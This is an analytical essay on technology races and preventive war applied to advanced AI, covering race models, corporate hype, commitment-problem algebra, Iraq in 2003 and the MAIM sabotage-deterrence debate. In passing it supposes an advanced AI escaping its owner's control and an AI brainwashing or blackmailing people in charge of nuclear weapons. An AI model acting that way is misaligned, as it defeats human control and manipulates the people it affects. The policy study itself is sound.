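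Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to the allied countries to prevent an arms race, but the panel asked instead whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The paper considers two ways of showing the bomb to Japan. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have been very bright, but its light would have faded to a tenth of its peak within about eight seconds. Few officials would have seen it, and it would have left nothing to show the others. An explosion over a forested mountain within 50 kilometers of Tokyo would have left a circle of burned and fallen trees three kilometers across, which anyone could visit. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might possibly have had as much effect as bombing two distant cities.

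Japan's reaction to Hiroshima is the best available evidence on this question. The army's leaders received an accurate report of the destruction but reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb could have been conventional. A demonstration that burned a forest would have been easier to deny than the loss of a city. But Japan's reaction also weakens the panel's assumption that military use would be convincing. Von Hippel and Yoshida, like many historians, think the Soviet attack on August 8 did more than the bomb to bring about the surrender.

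Hiroshima convinced the Soviet government that a bomb was worth a far greater effort, and Ord reports that the Soviets scaled up their program immediately afterward. Proof that a bomb could work was one reason among several. The bombing also showed that the United States was willing to use the weapon, the end of the war had freed resources, and Soviet spies had already supplied a great deal of information about the bomb. But the spies could not give Stalin the same proof, since agents can be mistaken or working for the other side.

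The Americans revealed part of their secret work on the atomic bomb by trying to hide it. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of leading American physicists were disappearing from the journals and concluded that those physicists must be working on a bomb. In 1945 the first printing of the Smyth report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, which can shut down a reactor. Censors removed the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

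### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether rivals in a technology race are safer when they know each other's strength. Two states compete to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster harming both. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state's chance of winning is

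1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning, so luck still matters a great deal. If m is 10, the same lead gives a chance of more than 99 percent. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η (enmity) is how much a state minds its rival winning. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

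Learning a rival's capability can make a state more careful or less. A state that finds itself far ahead has room to be careful, and one that is far behind has little reason to take risks. But if the two discover that they are nearly level, each may cut safety to get in front. The effect is clearest when the better performer always wins and both sides know everything. The leader's safety then equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 allows complete safety, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90 percent chance.

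Averaged over all possible capability gaps, the effect of revealing capabilities depends on m, which measures how strongly small leads decide the race. In one example with high enmity, revealing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When m is low, luck matters more, so cutting safety gives little advantage, and openness stops weak states from gambling out of a mistaken fear that they are far behind. When m is high, the danger of a close contest outweighs this benefit. On average, states that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

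The historical examples fit the model unevenly. The United States learned from Sputnik that it was in a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up a delayed satellite program, as the model predicts. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without starting a race. The missile gap illustrates how hidden information can drive a build-up, but it fits less well as an example of a state taking risks because it believes it is behind. Its main result was more missiles, while the model is about developing technology less carefully.

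The model also leaves out bluffing, because any information the states receive is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that later models let states choose what to disclose. A boast like Khrushchev's could combine the disadvantages of both conditions by convincing a rival that the race is close when it is not.

### Claims about AI

AI companies make claims to investors, regulators and rivals, who have different reasons to care whether those claims are true. When addressing investors, companies are mainly tempted to exaggerate. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to respond instantly to speech and live images. Google had given the model still pictures and written prompts, and had shortened the delays. In March 2024 two American investment firms paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. If exaggeration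 can bring in tens of millions of dollars, a penalty of that size deters it only when companies also risk much larger losses, such as damage to their reputation.

Releasing a product is a better signal than releasing a video, because customers can test a product. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture is better still, because a company without a capable system would find it extremely hard to produce one, and anyone can check the proof without learning how the company trained its model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore satisfies the signalling condition while revealing little that the company wants to keep secret. On its own, the proof does not show how much human guidance the AI needed or how often it failed at similar problems.

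Critics charge that the companies' larger claims, that AI will transform the world within a few years, are hype. Emery-Xu and colleagues made a version of this charge in 2023, warning that language models had produced excitement about human-level AI even though experts thought it was decades away. Their example is less convincing now, because AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected on problems with checkable answers. But the danger they describe remains. If governments believe that progress is rapid and certain, they will expect small leads to decide the race and will sacrifice safety, even if the belief is false.

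Talk of a race with China also serves the companies' interests. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 OpenAI told the American government that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. These arguments could be correct, but the companies would have made them even if they were not.

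Defenders reply that people in the industry also issue warnings that cost them something. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth as a result, though OpenAI later let former employees keep theirs. This is strong evidence that he was sincere, since someone only pretending to be worried would have been unlikely to do it, but, as with Perón, it does not show that he was right.

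A company's warning about its own product is hard to interpret because it can both help and hurt the company. It implies that the product is powerful, which may please investors, and it may encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. But it can also bring tighter regulation, and plaintiffs can quote it in court. The warning is more convincing if the company gives up revenue because of it, for example by canceling a release. Comparing what the company tells different audiences also helps. If it tells investors that its product is revolutionary and regulators that it is ordinary software, it is misleading at least one of them. A company that has to tell both the same thing gains less from exaggerating, because claims that attract investment also attract regulation.

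Rivals may respond to a claim by speeding up. In the model, the effect of openness about AI depends on how bad losing the race would be (η) and how reliably a small lead in capability wins it (m), which people easily confuse. The belief that superintelligence would give one state a decisive strategic advantage concerns η and does not settle m. If chance discoveries and leaks often let followers catch up, m is low and sharing information should reduce the danger. If AI speeds up its own development so much that the leader pulls steadily away, m is high, and publishing scores that show two companies or states to be almost level could encourage both to cut safety. Nobody has measured m for AI, and it could rise as the technology matures.

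### Why informed officials may still not believe

Even an honest and well-supported claim may not change what officials do. For OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures and some economists in *AI and International Security*. One interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this view, officials have read about what AI can do but need to use it themselves before they believe it enough to act.

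Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to direct the Pentagon's AI center, blamed contradictory claims, saying that officials are torn between hearing that AI "will end the human race" and hearing that it cannot add four-digit numbers. An official can test the second claim in a minute and would find that current models can add. The first is about the effects of future systems, so no present test can settle it. Someone who hears the two as rival opinions about "AI" may settle on a view halfway between them, although the answer to one reveals almost nothing about the other.

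Pruet and colleagues argue that such uncertainty may have created a period of "false stability", in which governments put off expensive changes because nobody can show that they are needed. Their example is American missile submarines, which are safe only while they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the sensors could have improved as much as they would in a century at today's rate, while the navy would still be introducing submarines designed for the old rate. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science.

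The interviews are useful for understanding how officials think, but they are weak evidence of how common the belief gap is. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 people, one of them OpenAI's own chief economist, and do not report how many held each view. OpenAI also benefits if governments take AI more seriously and use more of it. The phrase "belief gap" implies that the doubters are wrong, but an official who has heard the evidence may be discounting it for good reason, as American officials did with Molotov's hints.

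Another obstacle is that officials can believe every claim about a technology and still lack the staff, budget or authority to respond. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that an armed force that cannot absorb AI is like a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Hands-on trials would help with both obstacles, since officials would see what current models do and where their own organizations get in the way. Officials would learn less about future systems, and a few impressive or embarrassing results could easily make them too sure of what comes next.

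## When belief in a rival's future technology leads to attack

Officials who believe in a rival's future technology may decide to attack before the rival has it. This is puzzling if leaders are rational, because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides expect the same outcome, they could agree to it in advance and avoid that loss.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach a settlement. They may misjudge each other because they have secrets and reasons to lie about them, as Khrushchev did about his missiles. They may also fight even when they agree about who is stronger, because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, which is known as the commitment problem.

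Fearon's example is Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and its leaders might have wanted to promise Germany and Austria restraint in the Balkans. But the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there and Austria would have had to accept it. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. He thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the First World War by itself, since they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

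Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift in a single step by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. If the shift is slow, the declining state loses a little at a time, and no single loss is worth a war.

### How sure a state must be before it attacks

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and keep the prize from then on. The war costs it the equivalent of c a year, so fighting is worth p − c a year on average. Each year counts d times as much as the year before, which makes a steady income of 1 a year worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d). Therefore

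value of war now = (p − c)/(1 − d)

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only just enough to make war not worthwhile. That is p − c if nothing has changed. If the rival has the new technology, the declining state's chance of winning has fallen by s, and the offer falls to p − s − c. The declining state believes with probability q that this will happen, so

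value of peace = 1 + d(p − c − qs)/(1 − d)

The state attacks if war is worth more than peace. Multiplying both values by 1 − d gives

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p − c) − dqs

and collecting the terms gives

dqs > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)

The left side is the loss the state expects from waiting. The right side is the most its rival can offer this year beyond what war would bring. Fearon's model has no q because both of his states know the shift is coming. When q is 1, the two conditions are the same except for how he counts costs.

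If p = 0.5, c = 0.2, d = 0.9 and s = 0.3, war now is worth 3 to the state. Peace is worth 3.7 if the state is sure the technology will not arrive, and only 1 if it is sure it will. The state attacks once q, the probability it assigns to the technology arriving, exceeds about 0.26, so it can go to war over the technology even when it thinks the technology will probably not arrive.

The formula holds only if p − s − c is not negative. A rival cannot offer less than nothing, so once its offer reaches zero, a further fall in the declining state's chance of winning a war does not reduce what that state receives. In the example, the offer has just reached zero, so a larger s would leave the threshold at 26 percent.

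If the technology could arrive in a month instead of a year, the rival's generous offer would last only a month, and the threshold for attack would fall from 26 percent to about 2 percent. The threshold also falls if the rival offers less. A rival that does not realize it is frightening anyone might offer only half the prize for the year, and then a belief of about 7 percent would be enough for an attack.

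These thresholds also depend on who benefits from avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the offers, so it keeps all the savings from peace. Powell analyzes a version where the declining state makes them. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the other numbers stay the same, the declining state does not attack even when it is certain of the shift. If it is extremely patient, it attacks only when q is above about 83 percent. The danger of a given belief therefore depends as much on how the two states bargain as on the technology.

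### Nuclear war and national survival

If c is greater than p, war is worth less than giving up the whole prize, and no value of q is high enough to justify an attack. This is the usual reason for expecting nuclear powers not to fight each other. If a nuclear war would cost five times the value of the prize, even a state sure of losing the prize should give it up rather than attack.

The argument assumes that the state survives the loss. Suppose instead that a rival with superintelligence would end the state's independence, a loss of L a year. The state now attacks if

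dqL > (1 − d) + (c − p)

With p = 0.5, c = 5 and d = 0.9, the threshold for q is 51 percent when L is 10 and 5 percent when L is 100. A government that values national survival above everything else treats L as unlimited, so its threshold falls toward zero.

But such a government has to count the danger of war in the same way. If the war would destroy the state with probability w, it carries an expected loss of wL. As L grows, every other term becomes negligible and the condition becomes

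dq > w

The state attacks only if war is less likely to destroy it than waiting is. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.2, it would accept up to an 18 percent chance of destruction, or 9 percent if the attack had only an even chance of stopping the rival's program. If nuclear retaliation would certainly destroy the state, it never attacks. Leaders who value survival above everything could therefore start a nuclear war, but only if they think their country would probably survive it.

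Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view without using algebra. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes their warning that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe both that a rival's AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them and that force could prevent this without a general war.

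Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result about racing to build AGI. If an AI disaster would ruin both sides whoever caused it, and coming second means losing sovereignty, then the size of the disaster does not deter either side from racing, since each faces the same ruin if its rival goes ahead. This result does not apply to a preventive attack, because a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Tan also assumes that the loser of the race gets approximately nothing, which is among the most disputed claims about AGI's effects.

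### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

In the AI dispute, s is how much a state's chances would fall if its rival got superintelligence first. Fearon thinks s would be small between nuclear powers. In a 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that it is too dangerous to invade a country that could destroy some of the invader's cities, even if the invader has far better weapons and a far larger economy. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A state with AGI could avoid this danger only by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or by stopping almost all of them in flight.

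Fearon's main argument against the surprise attack is that nobody could test it. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at nearly the same time. If there were 300 targets and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be only 5 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it would be 97 percent. The attacker could not learn which figure was right, because it cannot rehearse against the enemy's real forces. Engineers can learn from an air traffic system because it runs every day, but a disarming strike happens once. An AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check.

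The defender also has many ways to make the attack harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons on the seabed. If its rival built a very good missile defense, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines could keep some in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

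Others think AI might succeed anyway. Rendall and colleagues list several writers who worry that it could locate submarines and mobile launchers or produce a leakproof missile defense. The targets may also not be independent, since a single flaw in the enemy's command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the weapons would probably be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons. But he thinks sensible discussion of policy is impossible if writers may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, and that the only rational course would then be to try to destroy all work on AI everywhere at once.

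Fearon's point about testing is more reassuring about the leading state than about the one falling behind. Although the leader cannot be confident that a disarming strike would work, the rival deciding whether to attack preventively cannot be confident that such a strike would fail. Fearon expects the rival to protect its nuclear forces instead, which would cost far less than a war. This seems right if the rival has a few years to do so, though he accepts that the resulting arms race would bring its own dangers.

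The shift could also be larger in disputes that do not threaten a nuclear power's survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so whoever controls it gains more than territory. Powell shows why such prizes are hard to bargain over. Two sides can keep adjusting the terms if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. But if one concession shifts it suddenly and sharply, as handing over a mountain pass might, the side that gives it up may be unable to resist the next demand, so it may prefer to fight at once.

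### What leaders believe

A government that disagrees with Fearon may attack even if he is right. Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AGI to do than on what it will actually do or how soon it will arrive. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. But he doubts that the American government could do much about overselling, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to make large claims and more influence than the government over what people think of AI.

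Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which implies a low q. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But leaders could change their minds quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate. Rendall and colleagues think a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

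According to Clark, advisers who teach government leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare for it, but also give them the belief that makes an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would not solve this, because they would then also be complacent about losing control of the technology.

A leader's q depends on all four kinds of claim, so it can be low even when the leader is nearly sure that the technology is possible. The minister in the earlier example arrived at 7 percent. With the numbers used above, that is far too low to lead to an attack if the shift would take a year, but more than enough if it would take a month. Doubt about superintelligence therefore protects much less against an attack if leaders expect the technology to arrive suddenly.

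Chinese leaders may also not think they would lose much if Americans reached AGI first. Mueller suggests they might be content to let that happen, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American laboratories and have little reason to bomb them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### A long period of uncertainty or a fast race

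Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which of these conditions is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race could be safer if the main governments and companies could see one another's test results and the scale of their computing. She expects AGI, once it arrives, to help governments foresee how a rival would react to a threat or a blockade.

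Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. The superpowers took decades to work out deterrence and set up ways to talk to each other, but the situation in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first on incomplete information. Automated weapons could also escalate a clash before people understood what was happening.

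A faster race may shorten the dangerous period, but it may also raise the chance of war in each year. Nobody knows the yearly chance at either pace, but suppose it is 2 percent in a slow race. The chance of war is then 33 percent over twenty years and 10 percent over five, so shortening the period helps a great deal if the yearly chance stays the same. If the faster race raises it to 8 percent, five years are about as dangerous as twenty years of the slow race.

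Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but transparency does not always prevent war. It moves q, the estimated probability that the rival will succeed, toward zero if the rival has nothing and toward one if it is about to succeed. Powell makes a related point about the 1930s. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for years and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after learning that he wanted more than it would give. If superintelligence would be decisive, accurate information that a rival was close to building it could also lead to war.

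Two other contributors also doubt that AGI would predict wars well. Fearon thinks wars depend on too many interactions that nobody can observe, and Mueller thinks there are too few past cases to learn from.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur if AGI does not arrive as a single observable event. A state would then find it harder to identify its last good moment to attack, and might either keep waiting or attack too early for fear of missing it.

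### Who would attack

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Based on the formula, this may be because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works, so it has little doubt a rival could build it too. If AGI has also made the state much stronger, its chance of winning is high and its costs are low. With p = 0.9, c = 0.1, d = 0.9 and s = 0.4, it attacks once q passes about 6 percent. This would not apply against a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, because c would then be very large.

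Their framework has four variables. The expected shift in power corresponds to s, q and the speed of the change, while the effectiveness and cost of an attack correspond roughly to p and c. The fourth variable, how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is, does not appear in the formula, which assumes that a stronger rival will demand as much as it can get. Leaders who trusted a rival to be moderate would accept a much larger shift, as most of America's allies do.

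*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly from the commitment problem. This only partly contradicts Burdette and Demelash, who are less worried. In a passage that Clark quotes, they also say that war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting lead. Anyone who thinks leaders will come to expect all of this should be more worried than Burdette and Demelash are.

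A preventive attack does not have to start a major war. States could use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination, which cost much less than an invasion and are easier to deny. Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if trying is expensive. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single round of the race between the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

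Mueller suggests preventing attacks by protecting data centers, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, by threatening retaliation, which gives the attacker more to lose, and by reassuring rivals, which makes them less afraid of the coming shift in power. A government cannot make full use of all of these, because protecting its data centers rules out reassuring a rival by leaving them exposed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favor making the industry more resilient, which Mueller thinks poses little threat to anyone else. In Fearon's 1995 model, a rising state may also gain by giving up some of its new strength, since this can save it from being attacked.

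### Iraq in 2003

The American invasion of Iraq is a well-documented case of a state attacking over a weapons program it could not confirm. Political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro use it to illustrate their theory in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Fearon and Powell mostly treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, but a government chooses whether to build a weapon. If its enemy could see that choice, the threat of attack would deter the government and there would be no war. But a government that can hide its program may try to finish in secret, so its enemy may attack without proof.

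This theory implies that most preventive attacks can hit states that have no secret program. Suppose the enemy attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a program is above 26 percent. If suspected states armed more often than that, the enemy would always attack and arming would be pointless, but if they armed less often, it would never attack and arming would be safe. The share of suspected states that arm therefore settles near 26 percent, and about 74 percent of the attacks hit states that have no program. A stronger attacker has a lower threshold, so a larger share of its attacks are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

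The United States was a very strong attacker in 2003. It had defeated Iraq easily in 1991 and expected to do so again. With p = 0.95, c = 0.05 and the earlier values of d and s, the threshold is about 4 percent. The evidence was ambiguous. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon between 2007 and 2009, but the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence inadequate. The agencies also disagreed about whether some aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium or making rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

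North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the evidence of its nuclear program was much stronger than the evidence against Iraq, but the United States did not attack it. Fearon notes that Seoul is close enough to the North to be dangerously vulnerable even to conventional missiles. North Korea had the higher q but escaped attack because its c was much higher, as the theory predicts.

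The timing of the Iraq war is harder to explain by fear of future weapons. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American leaders may have been willing to attack over even a small chance of a hidden program, which no inspection could have ruled out. Or they may have had other reasons for the war. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, said that year that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. If other reasons were enough by themselves, Iraq is a poor test of whether fear of a rival's future weapons leads to attack.

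American leaders also badly underestimated c, and too much optimism about a war can lead to a mistaken attack, as can overestimating a rival's weapons. In 2002 a White House adviser suggested the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion, and other officials thought this too high. The United States eventually spent more than $800 billion. If American leaders had expected c to be 0.4 instead of 0.05, the threshold in the example would have been about 17 percent.

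Nobody in 2003 doubted that atomic bombs work, but a government considering an attack over superintelligence would have to judge whether the technology was possible and decisive, as well as whether its rival was close to having it. It would also have to interpret data centers, which are even more ambiguous than Iraq's aluminum tubes because the same chips can serve ordinary customers.

The two leading AI powers are much harder to attack than Iraq was, since both have nuclear weapons. But Brundage mentions that a country can operate a data center in another country. If the host country had no nuclear weapons of its own, a government might see so little risk in attacking the data center that it would act on weak evidence.

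## Deterring a technology that does not yet exist

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another's superintelligence projects by threatening to sabotage them. They named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

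They argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival controlled it. A rival in control could dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled superintelligence might threaten everyone. Any state that saw such a project nearing success would therefore have good reason to disable it, and if all states expect this, none should dare to seek dominance.

They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. At present, AI only assists human researchers. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability.

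The threatened responses would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and might eventually include attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to accept inspections.

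They present MAIM as a description of the world as well as a plan, writing that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI powers. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay making the same proposal, claims only that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Only the first claim can be compared with what governments are doing now, since the second is a forecast.

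### Premises and conclusions

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks the roles could be reversed. It has three premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
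2. China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying his three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM stops the United States from developing superintelligence on its own.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
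| China expects it but does not cause a serious delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The last row shows the most dangerous outcome, because both countries have acted on their threats and neither has given way. This would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, since the United States might continue its work in better-protected data centers.

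Delaney's 25 percent is a problematic estimate of whether deterrence works because his second premise requires actual sabotage. If American leaders held back because they expected sabotage, MAIM would have succeeded without any sabotage, but the second premise would be false. Delaney recognizes that the United States might decide not to race for this reason, but he leaves that possibility out of his multiplication.

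A reply posted under an essay by two critics of MAIM conceded that the original paper could have been clearer about whether it was describing MAIM or recommending it. Delaney thinks that whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse the future would be if China shared in shaping it. Someone who thinks safety research needs a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks the research is nearly finished, or that a nuclear war would be the worst outcome of all, should not.

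### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make MAD work and finds that MAIM clearly lacks most of them. The table shows the main differences.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | One state's bid for superintelligence |
| When the threatened act comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
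| Whether others can see the trigger | Satellites and radar detect missiles within minutes | Outsiders may be unable to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI research |
| Whether the act would work | Almost certainly, since a few warheads can destroy several cities | Uncertain, since developers can repair damage and start again |
| Experience behind the belief | Two destroyed cities and about 2,000 nuclear tests | Sabotage of other technologies, but no example of superintelligence |

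Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear missile will stay in its silo for decades, whereas an advanced AI might escape its owner's control. Nuclear powers also understand MAD, but few officials have heard of MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid. MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike, because the saboteur acts first. They suggest that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program are a closer parallel. Their reply answers the criticisms about retaliation, but Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the example provides little evidence of what the United States or China would do if the other sabotaged its most valuable industry.

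Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the name MAIM is misleading. He thinks MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so.

### Red lines and the power to stop a project

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing it, and other states must be able to explain it clearly and detect when a rival crosses it. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to, that the harm it threatens outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

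Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it is so close to the outcome the threat is meant to prevent. A company can also approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, by handing a little more of the research to AI each month. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do.

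Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an exact line can even encourage a rival to go right up to it.

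This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM's red line is vague, but not to the complaint that nobody can see when it is crossed. Everyone would notice a failed power grid within minutes, whereas even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, got widely differing figures for how much the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have less access and perhaps less time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, but a service that needed most of a year to be sure could be too late.

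They also hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unconnected with AI, but that would look much more like blackmail than self-defense.

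Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined rival. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never halted them. These exercises are weak evidence because their outcomes depend on the organizers' assumptions, but little better evidence is available.

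Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a rival that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and may choose safer methods than a recursion. This is a fair defense of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is weaker than the original claim that no power would dare attempt a bid for dominance.

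### False alarms

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), focuses on the mistakes states would make when monitoring rivals. A government might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing for superintelligence, when China was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might count the chips correctly but miss a better training method. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less computing than comparable American models.

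Even fairly accurate spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose an intelligence service assesses 200 foreign AI projects, 10 of which are real bids. It recognizes 9 of those and wrongly raises the alarm over 19 of the other 190, or 10 percent. Only 9 of its 28 alarms, about a third, are correct.

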